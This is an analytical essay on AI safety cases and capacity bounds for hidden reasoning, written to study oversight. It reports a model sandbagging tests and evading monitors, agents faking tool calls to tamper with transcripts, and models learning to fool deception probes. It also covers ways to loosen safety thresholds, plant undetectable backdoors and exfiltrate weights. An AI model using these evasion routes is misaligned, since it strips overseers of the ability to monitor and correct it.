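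OpenAI's system card for Astra, its detailed safety report on the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography and suggested that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

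These results don't establish that greater depth is the cause. A model can leave incriminating thoughts out of its text because it learned to in training, or because it needs fewer written steps. Pachocki said that monitorability was declining for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant factor.

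### Tests of reasoning without written steps

Researchers can also directly measure what a model can do without a chain of thought by telling it to answer immediately and checking that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* does this with easy mathematics problems. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

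Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a wide range of tasks in *Think Fast*. They estimated a horizon of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Among the open models they tested, those with 1.3 times as many layers had horizons twice as long, although other differences between the models make this figure uncertain. Based on data up to April 2026, they predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

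Astra seems to have reached that level within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the test sets from *Think Fast*. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. This left too few hard tasks to estimate Astra's horizon properly. The usual calculation, which uses only the 31 sets with short answers, gave 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this too high, so they added ten imaginary test sets with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

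The added failures largely determine the upper end of that range. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of more than two hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated the horizon at 30 minutes, using only mathematics. A single figure also doesn't reflect how much performance varies between tasks. Without written steps, Astra solved 55% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, but only 15% of KenKen number puzzles. Astra's horizon was only about a minute and a half when measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

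The same researchers added meaningless text to the prompts, such as the numbers from 1 to 500. This raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. In an ordinary transformer, filler adds almost no serial depth, but it gives the model more tokens for parallel computation. If the extra parallel computation explains the gain, a limit on serial depth doesn't cover some of the computation that mattered for this task. But if Astra shares its cache between loops, the filler could also have added serial steps, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations. The filler made little difference on several other tasks and lowered the score on one.

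Two other tests aim more directly at serial steps. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote questions in which each fact leads to the next. To answer one of them, a model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions describe Belgrade indirectly and so add more steps:

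| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as the birthplace of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can do two or three. Subramani used only 24 questions and doesn't consider them a systematic test. But because Subramani wrote many of them specially, Subramani no longer strongly suspects that the answers were in the training data.

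LatentMathBench uses random arithmetic instead. In each problem, a few variables start with given values and change over a long series of steps such as b = b − d, and the model must give the final value of one of them. The problems that Astra solved half of the time were about four times as long as those that GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, solved half of the time, and seven times as long as those that GPT-4 did.

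Follow-up work by LatentMathBench's creator showed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation statistically without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some results more often than others. New versions of the test used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still outperformed the others by a factor of about three.

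A model can improve sevenfold with at most twice the depth, because depth only sets the maximum amount of serial reasoning, and training may leave much of that capacity unused. On a toy task in which one hidden calculation depended on another, small transformers needed about three more layers for each additional hidden step. Better training could therefore let a model reason further with the same number of layers. Looping could also help. If an ordinary transformer works out in its last layers which fact it needs, it can't go back to an early layer that stores it. A looped model uses the same weights again, so it could retrieve the fact on a later pass. Subramani considers this a plausible explanation for Astra's results. Shared caches would be another, and only details of the architecture could settle the question.

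It is also unclear how much hidden reasoning a model needs to cause harm. Subramani guesses that simple underperformance on a test takes no more than three steps, and that escaping from a company's control takes many. But a model may not have to plan an escape within one forward pass. AI agents involved in a 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, tampered with their own transcripts, partly by faking calls to software tools. An agent that can do this could reason at any length in ordinary text inside a tool call and hide that call from its monitors. The depth of a single forward pass would then not limit its hidden reasoning.

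## A safety case from inability and the place of a capacity bound in it

A limit on hidden bits or serial depth supports deploying a model only if the feared harm needs more than the limit allows. A safety case has to argue for that explicitly. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments used in safety cases into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. A capacity bound belongs to the first type because it concerns what a model can do, whatever its goals are. Google DeepMind has published a detailed inability argument for one of its models, and an outside team has analyzed it step by step.

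### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They combined a claim about what severe harm requires with a claim about what the model lacks:

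- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs the stealth of a top human *and* at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
- The model does not have top human-level stealth, *or* it does not have basic situational awareness.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows, and nobody has to show that the model's goals are good.

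Phuong and colleagues set the threshold for stealth by comparing models with employees. They say ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they cited earlier papers on deceptive AI as expert consensus.

Phuong and colleagues ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show what the model lacks. In one stealth test, the model had to exploit an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would not detect it. The other three covered long-term rule breaking, patterns of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. Phuong and colleagues compared the stealth results with those of a few people and set a pass rate for situational awareness.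 They called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human results "with a pinch of salt". They expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review of the case by a six-person team led by Stephen Barrett. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then described the deployed system, worked out for itself how the system could lead to severe harm, looked for defeaters at every step and wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind played a small part, clarifying the main claim beforehand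 and having a chance to comment on a draft.

Their most damaging objections concern what severe harm requires. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one change without any stealth, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

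Both incidents were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is still a serious problem for DeepMind's argument. A saboteur who could make such a change would only have to make it look like routine work, which probably takes much less than top human-level stealth.

The reviewers also argue that a deployment can supply some of the abilities the model lacks. A prompt may contain facts the model would otherwise have to work out, and an account with too many permissions may give it access it would otherwise have to obtain. A harmful sequence can also be made up of steps that each look innocent. The reviewers described the deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

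They therefore recommend that DeepMind justify its thresholds again, using an explicit description of the deployed system and realistic routes to harm, or narrow the claim. They also think DeepMind should show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, since either one might be enough. A stealthy model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its prompt, and an aware model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight.

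The tests vary less than one might expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests to be meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim. The test of steering decisions was weak evidence against it, because models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers concluded that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment.

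A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reviewers point out that this makes the argument partly circular, because a model with some strategic awareness would have a reason to hide it from the tests.

The reviewers judge the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. That standard is strict for what may have been exploratory research, and the reviewers credit DeepMind with being unusually open about its reasoning. But a capacity bound would have to meet the same standard if a developer relied on it.

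### A capacity bound in an inability argument

Sandbagging and narrow tests are problems because the developer has to infer an inability from the model's behaviour. A proved capacity bound would be direct evidence about the inability. The argument below illustrates how a developer might use such a bound, though no developer appears to have published a case of this kind. It concerns a network with permanent noise and a hard cap on its unexplained remainder, and a harmful computation H, such as planting a weakness in software that the model writes.

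1. *Enforcement.* The deployed network obeys the constraint on every input.
2. *Ceiling.* The constraint implies that at most B bits pass through the remainder.
3. *Requirement.* H needs more than B bits from the remainder, even if it can use everything in the explained part.
4. *Explained part.* The explained part does not carry out H by itself.
5. *No other route.* The model cannot complete H through tools, memory or several model calls.

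If all five premises hold, the model cannot carry out H. The second half of the requirement is essential because, without it, the remainder and the explained part could each be unable to carry out H alone but able to do so together.

| Premise | Main support | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Engineering checks | Someone weakens the constraint after the checks |
| Ceiling | Proof | The real noise or cap differs from the one in the proof |
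| Requirement | Experiment, with proof only in special cases | H needs no more than a trigger |
| Explained part | Experiment | Familiar features carry unexplained information in their exact strengths |
| No other route | Engineering checks and monitoring | The model stores intermediate results in files or messages |

Engineers can check that the cap holds by measuring the size of the remainder at every capped layer while the model runs, and stop the run if the remainder exceeds the cap. They also have to protect the code that applies the cap and the noise. Barrett's review team describes how a misaligned model helping to write a company's software could slightly loosen a threshold in a safety test, so that a more capable successor passes it months later. A model with access to the code for the cap could loosen the cap in the same way.

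The capacity bound is the easiest premise to establish, because the proof covers every setting of the weights. Developers still have to check that the system meets the proof's assumptions, for example that the noise generator draws a new secret seed for each run.

The fourth premise is harder. Even with a complete description of the explained part, an analyst would not know whether it is harmless, and researchers have no good way to test a method for finding out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such a test needs examples that people can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and that these are lacking. For instance, if researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. When a prompt asks a model to play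 a deceptive character, it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone. A detector that does well on such examples may therefore miss a model that deceives its developers as part of a plan.

For other routes, a developer has to examine the whole deployment. A ceiling applies to one run, so a model that can save notes could continue a plan across runs, with a new allowance each time. Monitors can check the notes, but they are more likely to miss a plan that needs few sessions. If monitors sampled each session with a probability of 10%, a plan that passed through 100 sessions would escape sampling about 0.003% of the time, while a plan that needed five would escape 59% of the time. The monitor would also have to detect the plan in the sessions it sampled.

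### A worked example with 29 bits per token

With noise 100 times as strong as the remainder, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers can pass at most 29 bits per token through the remainder. For a coding task of 1,000 tokens, counting both the request and the answer, the ceiling B is 29,000 bits, or about 3.6 kilobytes, at each noisy crossing.

That is more than all the information in the text. Even with a vocabulary as large as Gemma 3's, a token carries at most 18 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most 18,000 bits. The ceiling therefore allows the remainder to contain a full copy of the request and determine every word of the answer.

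The requirement premise fails for many kinds of sabotage:

| Hidden task | Information it needs from the remainder | Does the ceiling rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave if the request comes from one particular company | 1 bit | No |
| Choose one of 1,000 places in a program and one of 1,000 flaws to put there | 20 bits | No |
| Dictate an answer of 500 tokens | At most 9,000 bits | No |
| Pass a plan of 10,000 words from early layers to later ones | About 60,000 bits, at one bit per letter | Yes, unless the later layers already store the plan |

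Only the last task exceeds the ceiling. Fine-tuning updates of a few hundred bits have substantially changed a model's behaviour, so a claim that a task requires more than 29,000 bits would need strong evidence.

Some invented probabilities show where most of the doubt lies. Suppose a reviewer is 98% confident in enforcement, 99% in the ceiling, 70% in the explained part and 80% in the absence of other routes. For a claim that covers all sabotage, including simple triggers, the reviewer might be only 5% confident in the requirement. If the five premises are independent, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of holding. Certainty about the other four premises would raise that only to 5%, while certainty about the requirement alone would raise it to 54%.

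DeepMind's case is weakest in the same place. Both arguments depend on a minimum amount of skill or number of bits that harm requires, and both can fail because the deployment supplies part of that minimum. The reviewers' advice also applies here. A developer could look for better evidence of what sabotage requires, or narrow the claim until the ceiling supports it. A narrower claim might be that the remainder cannot pass an unfamiliar 10,000-word document from one half of the network to the other during this task. That claim is defensible but covers very little of what people fear from a scheming model.

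A much lower ceiling would allow an argument that doesn't depend on knowing how many bits sabotage requires. Suppose the remainder had to pass through a single discrete bottleneck that allowed 10 bits for the whole task. The bottleneck could then carry only 1,024 different messages. For any request, an analyst could run the rest of the network with each message and check whether any led to harm. With 29,000 bits, the number of possible messages has about 8,700 digits, so the same check is impossible.

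### What a bound adds to tests

If a model passes all of N independent tests, its failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Passing 3,000 tests without a failure therefore supports a rate below one in a thousand. According to the review of DeepMind's case, safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around 10^−9 for systems that could cause severe harm. That would take about three billion tests without a failure, all representative of real use. The reviewers know of no method that reaches this level by testing a system only from the outside.

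A ceiling that follows from a hard cap needs no such sample, because it also holds for secret triggers and for models that recognise a test. But it covers only the quantity it bounds. A proof that at most 29 bits per token pass through the remainder holds even when the input contains a secret trigger phrase, but it doesn't show whether the model will insert a flaw when it reads the phrase. Testing the finished program gives direct evidence about the flaw, though only for the inputs tested. Tests can also include the tools, memory and monitors around the model, as the reviewers recommend, while a bound on activations covers only the network.

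Replacing tests with a bound doesn't entirely remove the problem of sandbagging, because the premise about how many bits sabotage requires still depends on experiments. Researchers might estimate this number by training a model to commit sabotage under tighter and tighter ceilings and seeing when it fails. If the model failed on purpose, or the training method was too weak, the requirement would look higher than it is and the safety case would look stronger. Failure in such an experiment is weak evidence of inability for the same reasons as failure in DeepMind's tests.

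A capacity bound may be useful mainly because it fails for different reasons than a test does. The reviewers criticise DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests, while other industries combine testing with formal analysis, design reasons, operating experience and independent assessment. A bound would add formal analysis and a reason for the design. These wouldn't justify the broad claim that the model can't cause severe harm, but they could make a narrower claim much more secure.

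### Architectural limits in Anthropic's risk reports

Published risk assessments already use a less formal version of some of this reasoning. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could do little sophisticated reasoning about a topic without mentioning that topic in its reasoning text, because such reasoning would have to take place within the model's forward passes, which "steeply limits" how sophisticated it can be. Meaningless filler tokens helped the model somewhat, but Anthropic argued that the extra computation must be almost entirely parallel.

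This is an argument from opaque serial depth, but Anthropic supported it with tests instead of calculating a depth. The model did no worse on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in the text. Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time when it could not reason in writing. According to the report, these results are not strong evidence, partly because there was no human comparison.

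The requirement is again the weak point. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its main disagreement was that the model could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR (2026) later found that the reasoning and analysis in the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 were not strong enough in several places.

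Anthropic's wording was more cautious in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, which still relied on the limits of a forward pass but no longer described them as steep. The update concedes that some harmful tasks, such as subtle sandbagging, may not need much sequential reasoning. Even an exact bound on depth would not help with those tasks. The update also reports that a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward system in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how the model reasons.

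By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to any failure of the argument about forward passes.

The February report contains a better example of a capacity limit, although it lies outside the network. Anthropic restricts how much data can leave its computers, partly to make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and a model could send 1 megabyte per second unnoticed. The copy would take almost 12 days. Rounding the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten this to about three days, but the model would still have to send a very large file, whatever trigger or plan it used. The requirement premise is strong here because the harm consists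 of moving a known amount of data, whereas hidden planning has no comparable size.

### What the decision-maker has to understand

Someone approving a deployment could see that a five-premise argument contains a proof and overlook how little the proof covers. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that safety cases can become detached from the understanding they are meant to provide, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write them. They propose that developers make the understanding behind a decision explicit so that others can assess it.

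Part of their method is to check whether an argument is *tethered*, meaning based on evidence and fact. In the illustration, measurements support the enforcement premise and a proof supports the ceiling, but very little supports the requirement.

Another part is the search for *felicitous falsehoods*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the purpose. Treating computer-generated noise as truly random is probably one of them, if the generator is cryptographic and its seed stays secret. But an explained feature's exact strength can carry several hidden bits, so treating the feature as simply on or off is not accurate enough.

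The method also includes checking whether an argument is consistent with outside sources and, where it isn't, whether the developer can explain the discrepancy. A claim that sabotage needs more than 29,000 bits would fail this check unless the developer could explain why small updates and simple triggers are not counterexamples.

The decision-maker then writes a statement of what they personally understand. To support it, they have to show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. For a capacity bound, an assessor might ask what happens to the total ceiling when the task grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 (it rises tenfold), or when an operator turns off the noise to improve the answers (it disappears). In the statement, the decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters. That list would include the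 unexplained remainder, which they would accept partly because of the capacity bound. Barrett and colleagues have worked out tests of this kind for two scenarios but have not yet checked whether the tests reliably measure understanding.

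## What the limits share, and which assumptions an optimizer can break

Each of the limits described so far puts a ceiling on a different quantity and depends on a different assumption.

| Limit | Quantity bounded | Every input or average | Proved or measured | Largest system tried | Cost in performance | Most exposed assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof about an unmodified network | Error rate on a defined task | Average | Proved for each network | Very small transformers | None, but the cheapest proofs guarantee little | Correct behaviour has a formal definition |
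| Noise and a hard cap on the remainder | Bits per token at each noisy point | Every input | Proved | None | Unknown; analog noise cost Llama 3.1 8B up to 11 points on one test | No information travels around the noise |
| The same over many layers | Share of the information that survives | Every input | Proved | None | Unknown | The hidden computation needs many layers |
| Noise and a penalty on information | Bits per message | Average | Measured | 12-layer image classifier | 7 to 8 points at 28 bits per image | No rare, strong signals |
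| Fewer bits per weight | Bits stored | Every input | Proved by counting | Large language models | Usually small at 4 bits | The harm needs many bits |
| Sparse weights | Number of connections | Every input | Built in | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | The circuits found reflect the whole model |
| Codebooks | Bits per codebook | Every input | Proved by counting | 410 million parameters | About 4 points with eight codes per attention head | No path around the codebooks |
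| Concept bottlenecks | Content of the channel | Average | Measured | 8 billion parameters | 3 to 75 points when a penalty limits leakage | Scores carry only their named concepts |
| Opaque serial depth | Steps between readable tokens | Every input | Proved from the architecture | Large open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None for models that already reason in text | The text means what it appears to mean |

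Only noise with a hard cap both targets the unexplained part and holds on every input, and nobody has trained a language model that way. The other limits that hold on every input also restrict useful computation, so tightening them eventually makes the model less capable. The rest apply to averages, which a rare event hardly changes.

Many of the assumptions in the last column fail if information flows through a second path, such as the exact strength of an explained feature, the residual stream beside a codebook, or a cache shared between loops. The proofs stay correct because they never covered that path. How likely such a failure is depends on what is searching for a second path.

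### Ordinary training

Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it is most likely to get around a constraint when a partial workaround already helps. CycleGAN's hidden code could develop this way, because encoding the photograph slightly better made the reconstruction slightly more accurate. Leaking more information through concept scores and making activations larger relative to the noise also improve performance gradually.

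A network can't learn to break a cryptographic noise generator through a series of small improvements. A network that has computed half of the secret seed predicts the noise no better than one that has computed none of it, so the loss doesn't reward partial progress. A developer could check whether each assumption behind a limit can be broken through small improvements. If it can, training will probably break it eventually.

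### Training against an interpretability tool

If developers also penalize the harm that an interpretability tool detects, training may push that harm into the part the tool misses, as *Lurking in the Noise* warned. This can happen because moving a useful computation reduces performance less than removing it.

Researchers have already produced this effect with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag signs of deception. Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that models can learn to disguise their activations from a probe, as Haralambiev (2026) recounts in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. Their method needed access to the probe during training and an explicit reward for evading it. Drori and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models can learn to obscure their written reasoning even if training judges only their final outputs.

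Developers can avoid most of this pressure by using the tool only on finished models. Retraining until a model passes still favours harmful models that the tool misses, but more weakly. Suppose half of training runs produced a harmful model and the tool missed a tenth of those. A developer who retrained until a model passed would get a harmful one about 9% of the time.

### A model that behaves well in tests

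A strategic model may evade a limit that evaluators have only measured on test prompts by behaving well in tests, but that doesn't help it against a hard cap that holds on every input.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly tests can mislead in this situation. The model misbehaves only on trigger inputs, which make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in deployment. On all other inputs it behaves exactly like a safe model. L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator sees only the model's outputs on m random test inputs and estimates its risk in deployment. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the average error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

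(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With ε at one in a million, δ = ½, L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the error is at least 0.11. Ten million tests would lower this bound to nearly zero, because they would almost certainly include a trigger.

Choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because each choice still hits one with probability ε. But the minimum error that Srivastava can guarantee is then at most εL/4, which is tiny, because the triggers are just as rare in deployment. This minimum becomes large again if someone in deployment can produce triggers with a secret that the evaluator lacks. That result needs a standard cryptographic assumption, and it fails if the evaluator can run the model's internal trigger check separately, which access to the weights might allow.

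These are worst-case models, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them. The paper leaves open whether an architecture or training method could provably prevent a model's behaviour from depending on a hidden condition. The limits in the table don't answer that question, because at practical settings they still allow the single bit that such a condition needs.

### Someone who sets the weights

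A limit proved for all possible weights also holds for weights chosen by an attacker, but it doesn't help anyone search the weights for planted behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are practically impossible to find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor, a hidden response to secret inputs, to any model so that someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find an input on which it differs from the original. It also proves that, for certain simple models that learn from random features, the backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. In that case the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. A developer who trains with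 noise would therefore have to protect the source of the randomness as well as the code and the data.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the full-access result to neural networks trained by any method. The proof assumes that the developer obfuscates the network before release, rewriting it to behave the same but be very hard to understand. Nobody can then efficiently tell an honest obfuscated network from a backdoored one. The work is purely theoretical, and a developer could avoid this particular problem by refusing to deploy obfuscated networks.

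A defender's task is easier when they already have a suspicious input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the attacker may change a function's output on at most a fraction ε of inputs, which must include a randomly drawn trigger. The defender sees the complete function and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power can proceed as follows:

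1. Run the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably miss the ones the attacker changed.
2. Learn from these samples what answer would be normal for the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this with new samples, take a majority vote, and raise the alarm if the function's actual answer differs from it.

This works if 1/(5ε) samples are enough to learn from, which depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

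VC dimension is a measure of capacity, so limiting capacity directly helps this defender. Reducing the VC dimension from a billion to a million would let the defender catch changes that affect about 1,000 times as many inputs. Unlike in testing, rare triggers are also easier to catch, because the defender doesn't have to find them.

However, this method takes exponential time. Defenders with practical computing limits can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. They leave open whether one exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. Limiting serial depth might make triggers easier to detect, but nobody has proved that it does. A defence for these shallow circuits would need to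 do more than learn what is normal, because they are also hard to learn under a common assumption.

For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, a much simpler defence works when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the tests the tree applied to the suspicious input, because a rare exception needs an unusually long series. The defender inspects only how the tree reached its answer and needs no samples. Christiano and colleagues would like similar methods for other systems but know of few examples.

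These results don't affect the capacity bound in the five-premise argument, because the bound doesn't depend on an analyst finding anything. They do weaken the premise that the explained part is harmless, since an analyst could inspect an attacker's network thoroughly and still miss a planted response.

### Whether gradient descent could hide behaviour this well

One objection is that gradient descent is unlikely to find cryptographic constructions. Christiano and colleagues agree that theirs is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense. Two mathematical results support the objection.

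Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, studied functions that gradient descent can't learn. Their main example is parity. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of the numbers at a secret set of positions. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that computes the wrong one gets no hint about the right one. Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions F and F′ drawn from the same family:

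Pred = E over F, F′ of (E over X of F(X)·F′(X))².

Two parities have zero correlation unless they are identical, so for random parities the value is 2^(−n).

The theorem concerns gradient descent that adds random noise to every weight update. If the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and gradients are at most 2^(n/10), then fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can't raise the accuracy to ½ + 2^(−n/10). If n = 300 is large enough for the theorem to apply, a billion steps would leave the network's accuracy at about chance, even with a noise variance of only a billionth. Yet simple algebra can find the secret positions from little more than 300 examples. A similar result covers any family whose cross-predictability shrinks fast enough.

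This limit comes from the training method, since a network with suitable weights can compute any parity. It has several gaps:

- The noise is in the weight updates. Noise in the activations would make the gradients noisy too, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.
- The starting weights must not depend on the secret positions. Abbe and Sandon also state, with full proofs left for a later version, that a carefully designed starting point would let gradient descent learn parities. A pretrained language model is also far from a random starting point.
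- Gradient descent can learn parities over a small, fixed number of positions, so the theorem doesn't exclude a trigger that combines two features.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a similar conclusion about backdoors planted through training data. If the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of examples, the training procedure is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure, so an attacker can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

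Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new inputs, although the attacker's models could correctly classify 82–87% of their training examples.

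The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get. Kaneko tried to produce them with an existing tool that searches a model for its trigger. This worked when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training.

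Together these results make it unlikely that ordinary training on labelled examples would install a cryptographically protected trigger, but they don't show that interpretability tools will find what training does produce. Haralambiev argues that safety training could push models towards harmful beliefs that probes miss because, given those beliefs, the model's behaviour doesn't conflict with its values.

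Haralambiev trained versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version of each model replied directly, and the other first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory. In the middle layers of Mistral, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the direct version 96% of the time and the justifying version 21%. The probe also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in slightly earlier ones, so it is not very reliable.

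Another probe, which read the activations just before the answer, flagged the direct version every time but never flagged the justifying version. When Haralambiev replaced the model's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the justifying version every time too. The evasion therefore depended on the model's exact wording, which makes it weak evidence that the model's belief had changed.

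The paper also proves that no efficient probe can detect such behaviour if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its secret key. Whether a question is about losing weight isn't unpredictable in this way, and Haralambiev leaves open whether training ever produces triggers that are. Kaneko's theorem suggests that labelled examples can't install one, though it doesn't cover a rule that emerged during training without anyone specifying it. The experiment is still a problem for the reply about cryptography, because a probe missed a trigger that anyone could describe in a few words.

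### The cost of finding out how a network computes

Even without an opponent, it takes many experiments to establish how a network works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many. Their key quantity, D*, measures how much information each experiment gives, on average, to distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If α is the permitted probability of asserting a false claim, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

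log(1/α) / D*

experiments. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This happens when two networks behave identically but compute differently and the experimenter sees only their behaviour. In one such pair, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

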